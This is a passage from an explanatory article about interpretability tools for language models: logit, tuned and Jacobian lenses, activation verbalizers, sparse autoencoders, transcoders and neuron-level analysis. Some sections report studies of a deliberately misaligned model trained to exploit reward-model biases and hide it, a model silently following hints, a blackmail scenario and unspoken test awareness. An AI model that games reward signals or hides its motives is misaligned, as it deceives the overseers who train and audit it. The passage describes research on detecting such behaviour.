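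Anthropic is using such tools despite these problems, partly because the alternatives are getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly, and adds that investigations of misaligned behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

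## Which layers the display draws on

Each verbalizer learns to read a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. The choice matters because a model represents different things at different depths. Tools that need less compute can show every layer at once, but they work better at some depths than at others, and they give the user far more to look at.

### The edges and the middle

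Pixels, tokens and class names are easy to display because people fixed their meanings before training started. Training, by contrast, determined what the 2,304 numbers at Gemma 2 2B's thirteenth layer represent, and the number at a given position may have different roles at the fifth layer and the twentieth.

An interface can show quite a lot using only the model's input and output. On the Dallas prompt, a saliency map over the tokens could show that "Dallas" influenced the answer, and a list of output probabilities would show how much more likely "Austin" was than other cities. But neither would show whether the model identified Texas as an intermediate step.

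Some computations do not show up in the first or last layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word across a range of hidden layers was "orange". Without that instruction, the target word almost never came up.

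### The logit lens

In GoogLeNet, the output step can't be applied to mixed4d, because that layer's block of activations has a different shape from the last layer's. A display of mixed4d therefore has to get its meanings from somewhere else, such as feature visualizations. In a transformer, the residual stream has the same length at every layer, so the output step fits anywhere. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes advantage of this:

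logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one token and layer, and norm rescales h as the model does before its output step. W is the model's output matrix, which produces the token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to a 34-layer version of Gemma 3. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around the middle of the model, the lens lists words that could follow almost any "has", such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

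The model may well have computed "spider" earlier, in a form that the output step can't decode. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the output step scored "spider" by the first and "valley" by the second. If an early layer represents a spider as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers, the model ends up with (1, 0) and outputs "spider". The logit lens, applied to the early layer, skips the swap and displays "valley".

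In a real model, this problem shrinks in the later layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so by the last few layers there is little left to change. Layers further from the output give less reliable readouts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work showing that logit lens readouts are also biased towards certain tokens, and that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

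### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, from 2023, transforms each layer's activations with a matrix and a constant vector before the output step. Training fits both separately for each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

The tuned lens predicts the model's final answer too well to be useful for seeing intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on a prompt that Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after an intermediate step of identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens displayed "red" from about a third of the way through the model. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but lower in the list. The lens had learned to guess the answer from early signs of what kind of word was coming.

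In the first third of the model, the trained matrix barely changed the vectors. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant vector, which is the same for every prompt. A user would see more plausible words in those layers, but the improvement would depend very little on the text the model was reading.

The choice between these two lenses doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. This check was exploratory and used a single training run per model.

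### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also applies a matrix before the output step, but they calculate the matrix by measuring how the model responds to small changes, rather than training the matrix to predict the answer.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If someone nudges one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ, each number in the final vector shifts a little, and the Jacobian records how fast. For Gemma 2 2B it would have 2,304 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 5.3 million entries. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

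J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

In practice it works like this:

1. The model reads a passage of 128 tokens.
2. For each position t, the software computes how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the final vector at that position and at every later one.
3. It averages these Jacobians over all positions and then over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. This gives one fixed matrix per layer.
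4. To read an activation from a new prompt, it multiplies the activation by the matrix for that layer and applies the output step.

In the two-number example, the Jacobian is the swap. It turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens displays "spider". The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix leaves the vector unchanged.

The Jacobian from a single prompt combines what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging Jacobians over unrelated passages keeps mostly the general tendency. Because the averaged matrix contains nothing about the prompt on the screen, the readout shows what such an activation usually leads to, which may differ from what happens in that prompt.

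Including later positions matters a lot. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model recalls basketball as soon as it processes "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next word would rank "basketball" low, while the J-lens also counts words the model might produce later. In the quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, though Gurnee and colleagues report that these versions still looked better by eye in earlier layers.

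Nanda also explains why a Jacobian might avoid the tuned lens's tendency to show the answer early. A model that represents basketball in its middle layers will often then compute related things, and a lens trained on final predictions learns to include all of them. A Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains.

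The table shows what the three lenses displayed on the Mars prompt. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added before the output step | Nothing | Trained matrix and constant | Average Jacobian |
| Layers 38 to 58 | Fragments such as "valea" | "red" | "color", then other steps |
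| Later middle layers | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that each required the model to work out a known word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the hidden word most reliably in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for rhymes, typing errors and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last, although it was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token and the J-lens was the worst at it.

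A word's appearance in a readout doesn't prove that the model uses it, but researchers can test this by intervening, because each token in the J-lens corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6 when asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using directions from the other two lenses worked substantially less often.

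### What appears at each depth

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to 92, they contain recognisable concepts, which often stay near the top of the list over several neighbouring tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call these layers the workspace, after a theory in neuroscience about how the brain makes information widely available. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the token the model is about to produce. At "ook" in "crookedly", for instance, the readout changes from a fruit to "edly".

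The steps of a calculation can appear one after another within the middle band. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The results of all three steps start rising in rank early in the band. They separate around layer 71, with 21 reaching the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching located the steps at the same depths.

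The noise in the early layers is harder to interpret. Those layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that the average Jacobian can't translate. In an experiment that didn't depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names and inserted the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the blend. From about layer 38, it jumped from near one country's activation to near the other's at a certain mixture. This suggests that something in the model changes at about that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers have nothing to display.

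These boundaries are approximate. In some models the transition is more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is. Still, an unreadable list from layer 10 probably doesn't mean the tool is faulty, and a sensible word in the last layers may just be the next token.

### A viewer for positions and layers

Gurnee and colleagues built an interactive viewer around these readouts and demonstrate it on the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Sonnet 4.5 responds by counting to five. If an interface showed only this output, the model would seem to have ignored the second half of the request.

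The left column of the viewer shows the prompt above a table with one cell for each combination of token position and layer. Each cell contains the highest-ranked token, and users can hover over it to see more. If they select a position, a second column lists the full readout for that position at every layer, so they can follow how it develops through the model. A third column lists the full readout for one selected layer at every position, so they can compare all the tokens at the same depth.

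Users can also pin tokens. A heatmap under the table then shows each pinned token's rank in every cell, and line charts trace that rank along the two slices. In the demonstration, the pinned tokens include "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the response. These two suggest that the model was tracking how far it had counted. Words such as "thoughts", "claude" and "consciousness" are near the top of the list until the final few layers, where the next token replaces them.

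The table is good for exploring because users don't have to guess a word in advance. Pinning is better for following up on a guess, since the table doesn't show words that never rank first. But pinning also makes it easy to interpret results in hindsight. *J-Space* points out that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because we already know the intended answer. A short prompt yields hundreds of cells with many candidates in each, so a user who looks long enough will find a few words that fit almost any explanation.

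A viewer could help with this by showing the same cells from a second, slightly different prompt next to the first. In the citrus experiment, the appearance of "orange" was informative because the word was almost always absent without the instruction. The viewer could also show how far ahead the top token was, because ranks alone don't distinguish a narrow lead from a large one.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

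The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can name a concept directly only if the concept's name is a single token. On a question that involves photosynthesis without mentioning it, the closest token it displayed was "phot". When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens displayed "black". A reader who already suspects blackmail will understand this, but someone else might think of a colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens also work mainly with single tokens.

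Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with a "template lens". They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each lead up to one of them without using it. They got a direction for each word by averaging the model's activations at the ends of these passages and correcting for what the passages have in common. On questions whose hidden step was a word of up to four tokens, this lens did about equally well at every length, while the J-lens got much worse as the words grew longer. However, each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

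Even with longer words, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" wouldn't show how the three are related. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, raise a similar point in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues had estimated that about 25 token directions are active at a time in the middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that reading out tokens inflates this number, because several tokens can describe facets of one object or scene. An interface that grouped related tokens might therefore give a better idea of how many separate things are active at once.

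The lens also misses information that the model uses but isn't disposed to put into words. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of how long each line is. In one example, no numbers appeared in the readouts while it did this, but numbers appeared at twenty positions when the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage. In the middle layers, the active token directions never explain more than 10% of the variance in activations, so most of what an activation contains lies outside the display, and a missing word doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept.

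### How well it holds up elsewhere

Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and considers the J-lens a straightforward improvement on the logit lens. But he calls it an approximation and expects it to miss some concepts and show others incorrectly. He also thinks these errors matter more when researchers use the directions to intervene, because removing an imprecise direction removes only part of a concept and also disturbs other things.

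A reader who replied to the review tested a ready-made J-lens on a Qwen2.5-7B model that followed hints without saying so. The lens distinguished hinted from unhinted cases with a score of 0.746, where guessing would give 0.5. A method that used only the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set before the test, so the test did not show that the lens adds much to reading the transcript in this case.

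*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The readouts of both lenses partly reflected how common each token is in text, because the output step they share favours frequent tokens. Correcting for this changed the ranks from both lenses, but the J-lens still did worse. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than the models in the original study. Gurnee and colleagues would also expect the J-lens to score poorly if the test rewards predicting the model's output. Still, it would be unwise to assume without checking that the J-lens works on a small model.

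*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes an attempt to improve on a single average Jacobian. The method sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and combines them with weights, since one matrix may suit some kinds of activation badly.

### One model at two depths

Verbalizers provide the clearest example of what a designer can miss by choosing the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score responses during training), such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

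A verbalizer for a layer just before the model's midpoint described this motive. The researchers tried nine prompts, from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe, and read the activation at the marker where the assistant's turn begins. The descriptions included terms for reward-model bias, and some named the Oxford study. Verbalizers for a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never the idea that connected them.

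An investigator who sees only the later layer might conclude that the model has a strange but harmless preference for chocolate. The earlier layer shows that the chocolate is part of an attempt to please whatever grades the responses.

The verbalizers for the two depths came from separate training runs, which could account for part of the difference. But Lindsey and colleagues, using a different method, had also found features for reward-model bias near the midpoint and not at later layers. The layer two thirds of the way through the model is well inside the band where the J-lens finds abstract concepts in Sonnet 4.5. If Haiku 3.5 is organised similarly, choosing a layer within that band isn't enough to catch every concept in it.

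Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew which layer to try because of that earlier work. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no such guide. Training a verbalizer for every layer would take a lot of compute. Running a lens across all layers takes less, and might be a sensible way to narrow the choice, at least for concepts with a one-word name.

### One layer or many

A display of one layer is easier to read and leaves more room for detail. It also makes results easier to compare, if the designer chooses the layer before seeing the results. *U-Space* (2026), which studies when and why language models become uncertain, fixed its readout about two thirds of the way through each of three models, at layers 40 of 60, 42 of 64 and 27 of 40. It then repeated the measurement at every layer to see how much the choice mattered.

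A designer who uses many layers has to decide how to combine them. The display can either count a word as present if it ranks highly in any layer, or average over a band of layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averaged over layers 24 to 58 to check whether words in the readouts could reveal that a model recognised a test without saying so. Taking the best layer catches concepts that appear in only a few layers, but it also produces more chance matches. Averaging reduces chance matches but can miss those concepts.

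Combining layers can considerably increase the number of words a display shows. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read long lists of unrelated words and looked at the readout at each comma. When they counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the middle band, they found about six of the words read so far. At any single layer, they found only one or two. A user of the combined display might think the model was holding six words in one place, when they were spread across different layers.

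A grid can show each layer separately instead of combining them, but large models have too many layers to fit on one screen. Llama-3.1-405B has 126, so a ten-token prompt would fill 1,260 cells. PatchLens, the browser tool from Lincroft and colleagues, arranges tokens in rows and layers in columns, and fits 8 to 12 columns on a screen. Users can fold neighbouring layers into a coloured band and open it again, or set a step to show, say, only every second layer. They would need a step of about 11 to span the full depth of Llama-3.1-405B on one screen.

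Skipping layers can hide what a user is looking for. On the spider prompt, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first only at layers 22 to 24 of Gemma's 34. A grid that started at layer 1 with a step of 4 would show layers 21 and 25 and skip all three. It might be better to compute every layer in the background, fold some into bands to save space, and mark any folded band in which the top word changes.

Some tools use feature dictionaries that span several layers, which also avoids a long row of near-repeats. For a lens, though, the repetition is informative, because a word that appears across many layers is less likely to be noise than one that appears in only one.

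### Why some tools keep the plain logit lens

Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens on the logit lens, although the J-lens was available. Users can choose any model that a remote research service hosts, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B, and a tuned lens or J-lens needs separate matrices for each one. The team also wanted a display that beginners could understand. The logit lens repeats the model's own final step, while a fitted lens adds a step that isn't part of the model and that the interface would have to explain. The team accepts that the readouts are less faithful as a result, and states the limits next to them.

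The first of these reasons is weaker than it was. For each passage, computing a J-lens takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, but each pass covers all the layers. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens computed from ten passages beat both of the other lenses, and using a thousand improved it only modestly. For Gemma 2 2B, ten passages would require about 23,000 backward passes, after which each readout takes one extra matrix multiplication. The *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face offers ready-made matrices for specific open models, which people can explore on Neuronpedia. A service that lets users pick from a long and changing list of models would still have to fit the lens to each new one.

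The argument that the logit lens is easier to explain is stronger. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at this layer, which beginners can grasp quickly. The J-lens is harder to understand because it shows what activations like this one tend to make the model output, now or later, averaged over a thousand other texts. Gurnee and colleagues themselves find the logit lens very useful and say that it captures much of the same content in later layers. It's probably good enough for teaching how a prediction takes shape. Someone who wants to know whether a model used "Texas" as an intermediate step, or what it represents while copying a sentence about a painting, has more reason to fit a J-lens, because those words tend to appear in layers where the logit lens still shows fragments.

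## How a layer is divided into units

The lenses in the previous section divide a layer by the words in the model's vocabulary, which exist before anyone designs a display. Most other displays need different units. The network's architecture supplies some of them, and the designer has to compute or train the rest. The choice of units limits what a user can do, because a display can name, rank or remove only the units it divides the layer into.

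### Neurons, channels and positions

There are three obvious ways to cut the block of activations in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4d:

| Cut | Units | One unit | What the cut hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 | One detector at one position | Which neurons belong together |
| By channel | 528 | One detector at all positions | Where the detector responded |
| By position | 14 × 14 = 196 | All detectors at one position | Which detector responded |

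Dividing a layer into individual neurons keeps every number but splits what a person would call one thing across many units. A floppy ear covers several neighbouring positions, and several floppy-ear channels respond to it, so a single ear could take up dozens of entries in a list of neurons.

Dividing a layer by channel means adding up each detector's attributions over the whole photograph, so opposite effects can cancel. If a fur detector counts towards "labrador retriever" on the dog and equally against it on a cat in the background, its total is zero and it doesn't appear in the display.

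To divide a layer by position, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* draws one synthesised image for the mixture of activations at each position and arranges the images in a grid. The images don't show how strong the activations are, so a second version scales each cell by activation strength. A user can see roughly what the network detected in each part of the photograph, but if it detected an ear, fur and an outline at the same position, the cell blends all three.

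Many channels and positions rise and fall together, while others hardly respond. Olah and colleagues therefore expected better units to combine the ones that act together, even if those units spanned both channels and positions.

### Groups fitted to one photograph

Matrix factorization is a way to find such combinations. It rearranges mixed4d's activations into a table A, with a row for each of the 196 positions and a column for each of the 528 channels, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A. In non-negative matrix factorization, neither of these may contain negative numbers:

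A ≈ S × C, with S ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0, chosen to minimise the sum of squared errors

With six groups, S has 196 rows and 6 columns, and C has 6 rows and 528 columns. Each column of S is a heatmap of where one group is active, and the matching row of C lists how much of each channel the group contains. An interface can colour each group's region of the photograph and show a synthesised image of the group's mixture of channels. For the labrador, the six groups might be the ears, the snout, the fur, the legs, the grass and the fence.

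Describing six groups takes 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original 103,488. The groups keep the broad layout but lose variation within a group, because the proportions of the channels are the same wherever the group is active. If one ear droops more than the other, the ear group can be stronger on that side, but the droop detector can't make up a larger share of it there. Small things like a tag on the collar may disappear, since leaving them out adds little to the total error.

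Allowing only non-negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative, and means that groups can only add to each other. If negative numbers were allowed, a group could be something like "ear minus grass", which might help to reconstruct the table but is hard to picture. Olah and colleagues found that non-negative groups represented the activations less efficiently but seemed more independent and meaningful.

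Each photograph needs its own factorization, because fur and ear channels may rise and fall together on this dog but be unrelated in a picture of a rabbit on a rug. The third group in one display therefore has no connection to the third group in the next, and a user can't build up knowledge of a group over time. A designer could factorize the tables of many photographs together, but six groups would then have to cover everything in the collection.

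The groups also depend on whether the factorization has to reproduce activations, attributions or gradients. With activations, a fence that the layer responds to strongly gets its own group even if it had no effect on the label. With attributions, the groups show what produced the current label, so that fence matters little. With gradients, the groups show what would change the network's behaviour, which can include detectors that are currently inactive. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so the designer first has to rearrange the table, for example by putting positive and negative values in separate columns.

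Groups in different layers don't automatically fit together. To make them compatible, Olah and colleagues split each activation in an earlier layer according to how much it contributed to each group in a later one, and then factorized the enlarged table of activations. This tends to split a channel's activity between groups when it contributes to different later groups in different places. Olah and colleagues weren't confident that this was the best method.

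### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations from a few parts, but it learns the parts once, from a large body of text, and uses them for every input. Its dictionary of parts, called features, can be very large because only a few features need to be active at a time.

It has two halves. For a residual-stream vector x, the encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those activations:

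f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The function σ sets most feature activations to zero and never lets any of them be negative. Each row of W_enc is the reading vector of one feature, and each column of W_dec is its writing vector. For Gemma 2 2B, where x has 2,304 numbers, a dictionary of 16,384 features needs about 38 million weights in each of the two matrices. Training adjusts them to minimise

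L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the rebuilt vector moves away from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty. S(f) is larger when more features are active or when their activations are stronger, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A higher λ gives the user a shorter list of features but a less accurate reconstruction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of the sparse autoencoder that differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original version penalises the sum of the feature activations, which also shrinks activations that ought to be large. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Every token therefore gets the same number of features, whether it is "the" or "photosynthesis", and some of those listed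 for "the" may be there only to reach k. BatchTopK applies the limit on average over many tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, but the designer can't set the number of active features in advance.

The list omits the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild. Researchers measure how much this matters by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and letting the model continue. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that doing this at one layer usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that the conversion into compute is hard to get right, and the estimate concerns the autoencoders of 2024. But an interface could easily show the size of the missing part next to the list, so that users know when to distrust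 the list.

### What a larger dictionary changes

A designer has to choose the number of features before training. In one example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting. Dividing broad concepts into narrower ones would be harmless on its own, but the sparsity penalty also rewards less helpful changes in a larger dictionary.

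Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three values of each. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, and a blue square activates two of them. If each has an activation of 1 and the penalty is λ times the sum of activations, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination. If the two original directions are perpendicular and all writing vectors have length 1, a single "blue square" feature with an activation of √2 reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, although it contains no new information and the display no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles have anything in common.

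Feature absorption has a similar cause. The "sta" feature from the labelling experiment, which did not activate on "state", looks like an example. Every "state" begins with "sta", so the dictionary can activate one fewer feature by building the "sta" direction into the "state" feature and leaving the general one off. A user who reads the label "words starting with sta" would expect the feature to activate on "state". Its inactivity there gives the false impression that the model does not represent the spelling, when the "state" feature contains that information. Someone who uses the general feature to find or remove a concept will also miss words like "state".

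Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call features canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They tested completeness and atomicity, mostly on dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, they added features to it from a larger one, a technique they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the feature was missing from the smaller dictionary. If it gets worse, the feature repeats something already there and should replace its counterpart instead. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by how closely their writing vectors matched. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of them responds to "make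 sure", and where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger dictionary. Small dictionaries therefore leave some things out, as well as describing others more coarsely.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the features of large dictionaries are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" reconstructed the vectors of 49,152 features from a set of 2,304 smaller parts, using about four parts for each. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke down a feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from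 five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The parts also closely resembled features that a small dictionary learns directly from GPT-2.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the writing vectors, so the list of parts leaves out much of "Einstein". Still, the result makes it hard to treat features from a large dictionary as basic units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, but nothing in their results suggests that a larger dictionary would solve the problem, since the penalty keeps rewarding combinations.

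Interfaces usually offer one dictionary at a time and don't show how its features relate to those in dictionaries of other sizes. If interfaces linked features by matching their writing vectors, as Leask and colleagues did for stitching, a user could open the base64 feature and find the three features that replace it in a larger dictionary, or see that "Einstein" overlaps with "scientist" and "Germany".

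### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the contents of a layer at one point but does not show how the model computed them. Most of a transformer's layers have attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP block takes a vector from the residual stream, computes a long list of hidden numbers, and adds a new vector to the stream. Researchers usually call these hidden numbers the model's neurons.

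A transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from that block's input. Each feature then represents a step of the computation, such as going from "Dallas" to "Texas", and an interface can draw arrows from one step to the next.

Two other designs extend this across several layers or models:

| Tool | Takes in | Reproduces |
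|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input of an MLP block | The output of that block |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer, for each feature | The outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or several models | All of those activations |

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads at one layer but has a separate writing vector for that layer and each later one. If a model detects Texas at layer 8 and the next ten layers all strengthen that signal, ordinary transcoders may show ten or more nearly identical Texas features, while a cross-layer transcoder can show just one. The attribution graphs by Lindsey and colleagues use these units. Because the graph merges many small steps into one, a user can't see what each layer contributed.

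A crosscoder gives each feature one activation but a separate reading and writing vector for every place it covers. If the places are layers, a feature's writing vectors show where a concept first appears in the model and where it fades. If they are two models, the crosscoder becomes a tool for comparing them:

1. Both models, for example a base model and a version that someone has fine-tuned from it, read the same text.
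2. The crosscoder takes in their activations at each token and learns one shared list of features that has to rebuild both.
3. For each feature, the software compares the lengths of the two writing vectors. If they are similar, both models have the feature. If one is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the other model.

An interface can then sort thousands of features by this comparison and put those that fine-tuning appears to have added at the top. But the sparsity penalty can shrink a short writing vector to zero, which makes a feature that is weak in the base model look new. Before concluding that fine-tuning added a feature, a user should check whether the base model responds to the feature's top examples.

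### The case for going back to neurons

All of these tools exist because researchers gave up on neurons as units, a decision based on the ideas of polysemanticity and superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines polysemanticity as the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and tolerates some interference between them. This could work because a space of 2,304 dimensions has only 2,304 exactly perpendicular directions but room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Each neuron would then take part in many concepts, and someone would have to separate them before a display made sense.

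In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to discover that evidence in GoogLeNet, including its best-known example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share.

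GoogLeNet's last layer once seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons were also generally interpretable in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. Those in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, and there was no sign that limited size made individual neurons represent unrelated things.

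A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B provides the main figures for language models. It counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as do the feature pages for the Python model described earlier. Roughly 90% of these sides have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

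Cammarata attributes much of what still looks like polysemanticity to neurons that first detect one pattern and then extend from it to others during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and finally to the phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. The neuron would look arbitrary in a display that showed only the first and last of these, but showing the full sequence would explain how they are connected.

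Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one thing, and advises against treating it as precise. Any figure based on finding themes in examples also calls for caution, because the annotators in the BERT study found themes even for random directions. Evidence that a description predicts what a neuron does would be better.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that kind of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the description in three ways. It distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything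 in ten billion tokens of text. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that any such simulation could repair.

The first result is the least impressive, because random text rarely comes near a neuron's topic. The third is more informative, since the description has to get the strength right at each token. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the narrowness of top examples could be less of a problem than it seemed. In the experiments with image classifiers, though, people's predictions were already much worse at the 99th percentile, which is within that range.

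### What a neuron adds

Much of the older evidence concerned what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so they could use the Jacobian lens to turn that vector into words.

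One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. If a feature page showed only example texts, readers would think the neuron was polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. A list of output words next to the examples would show the connection.

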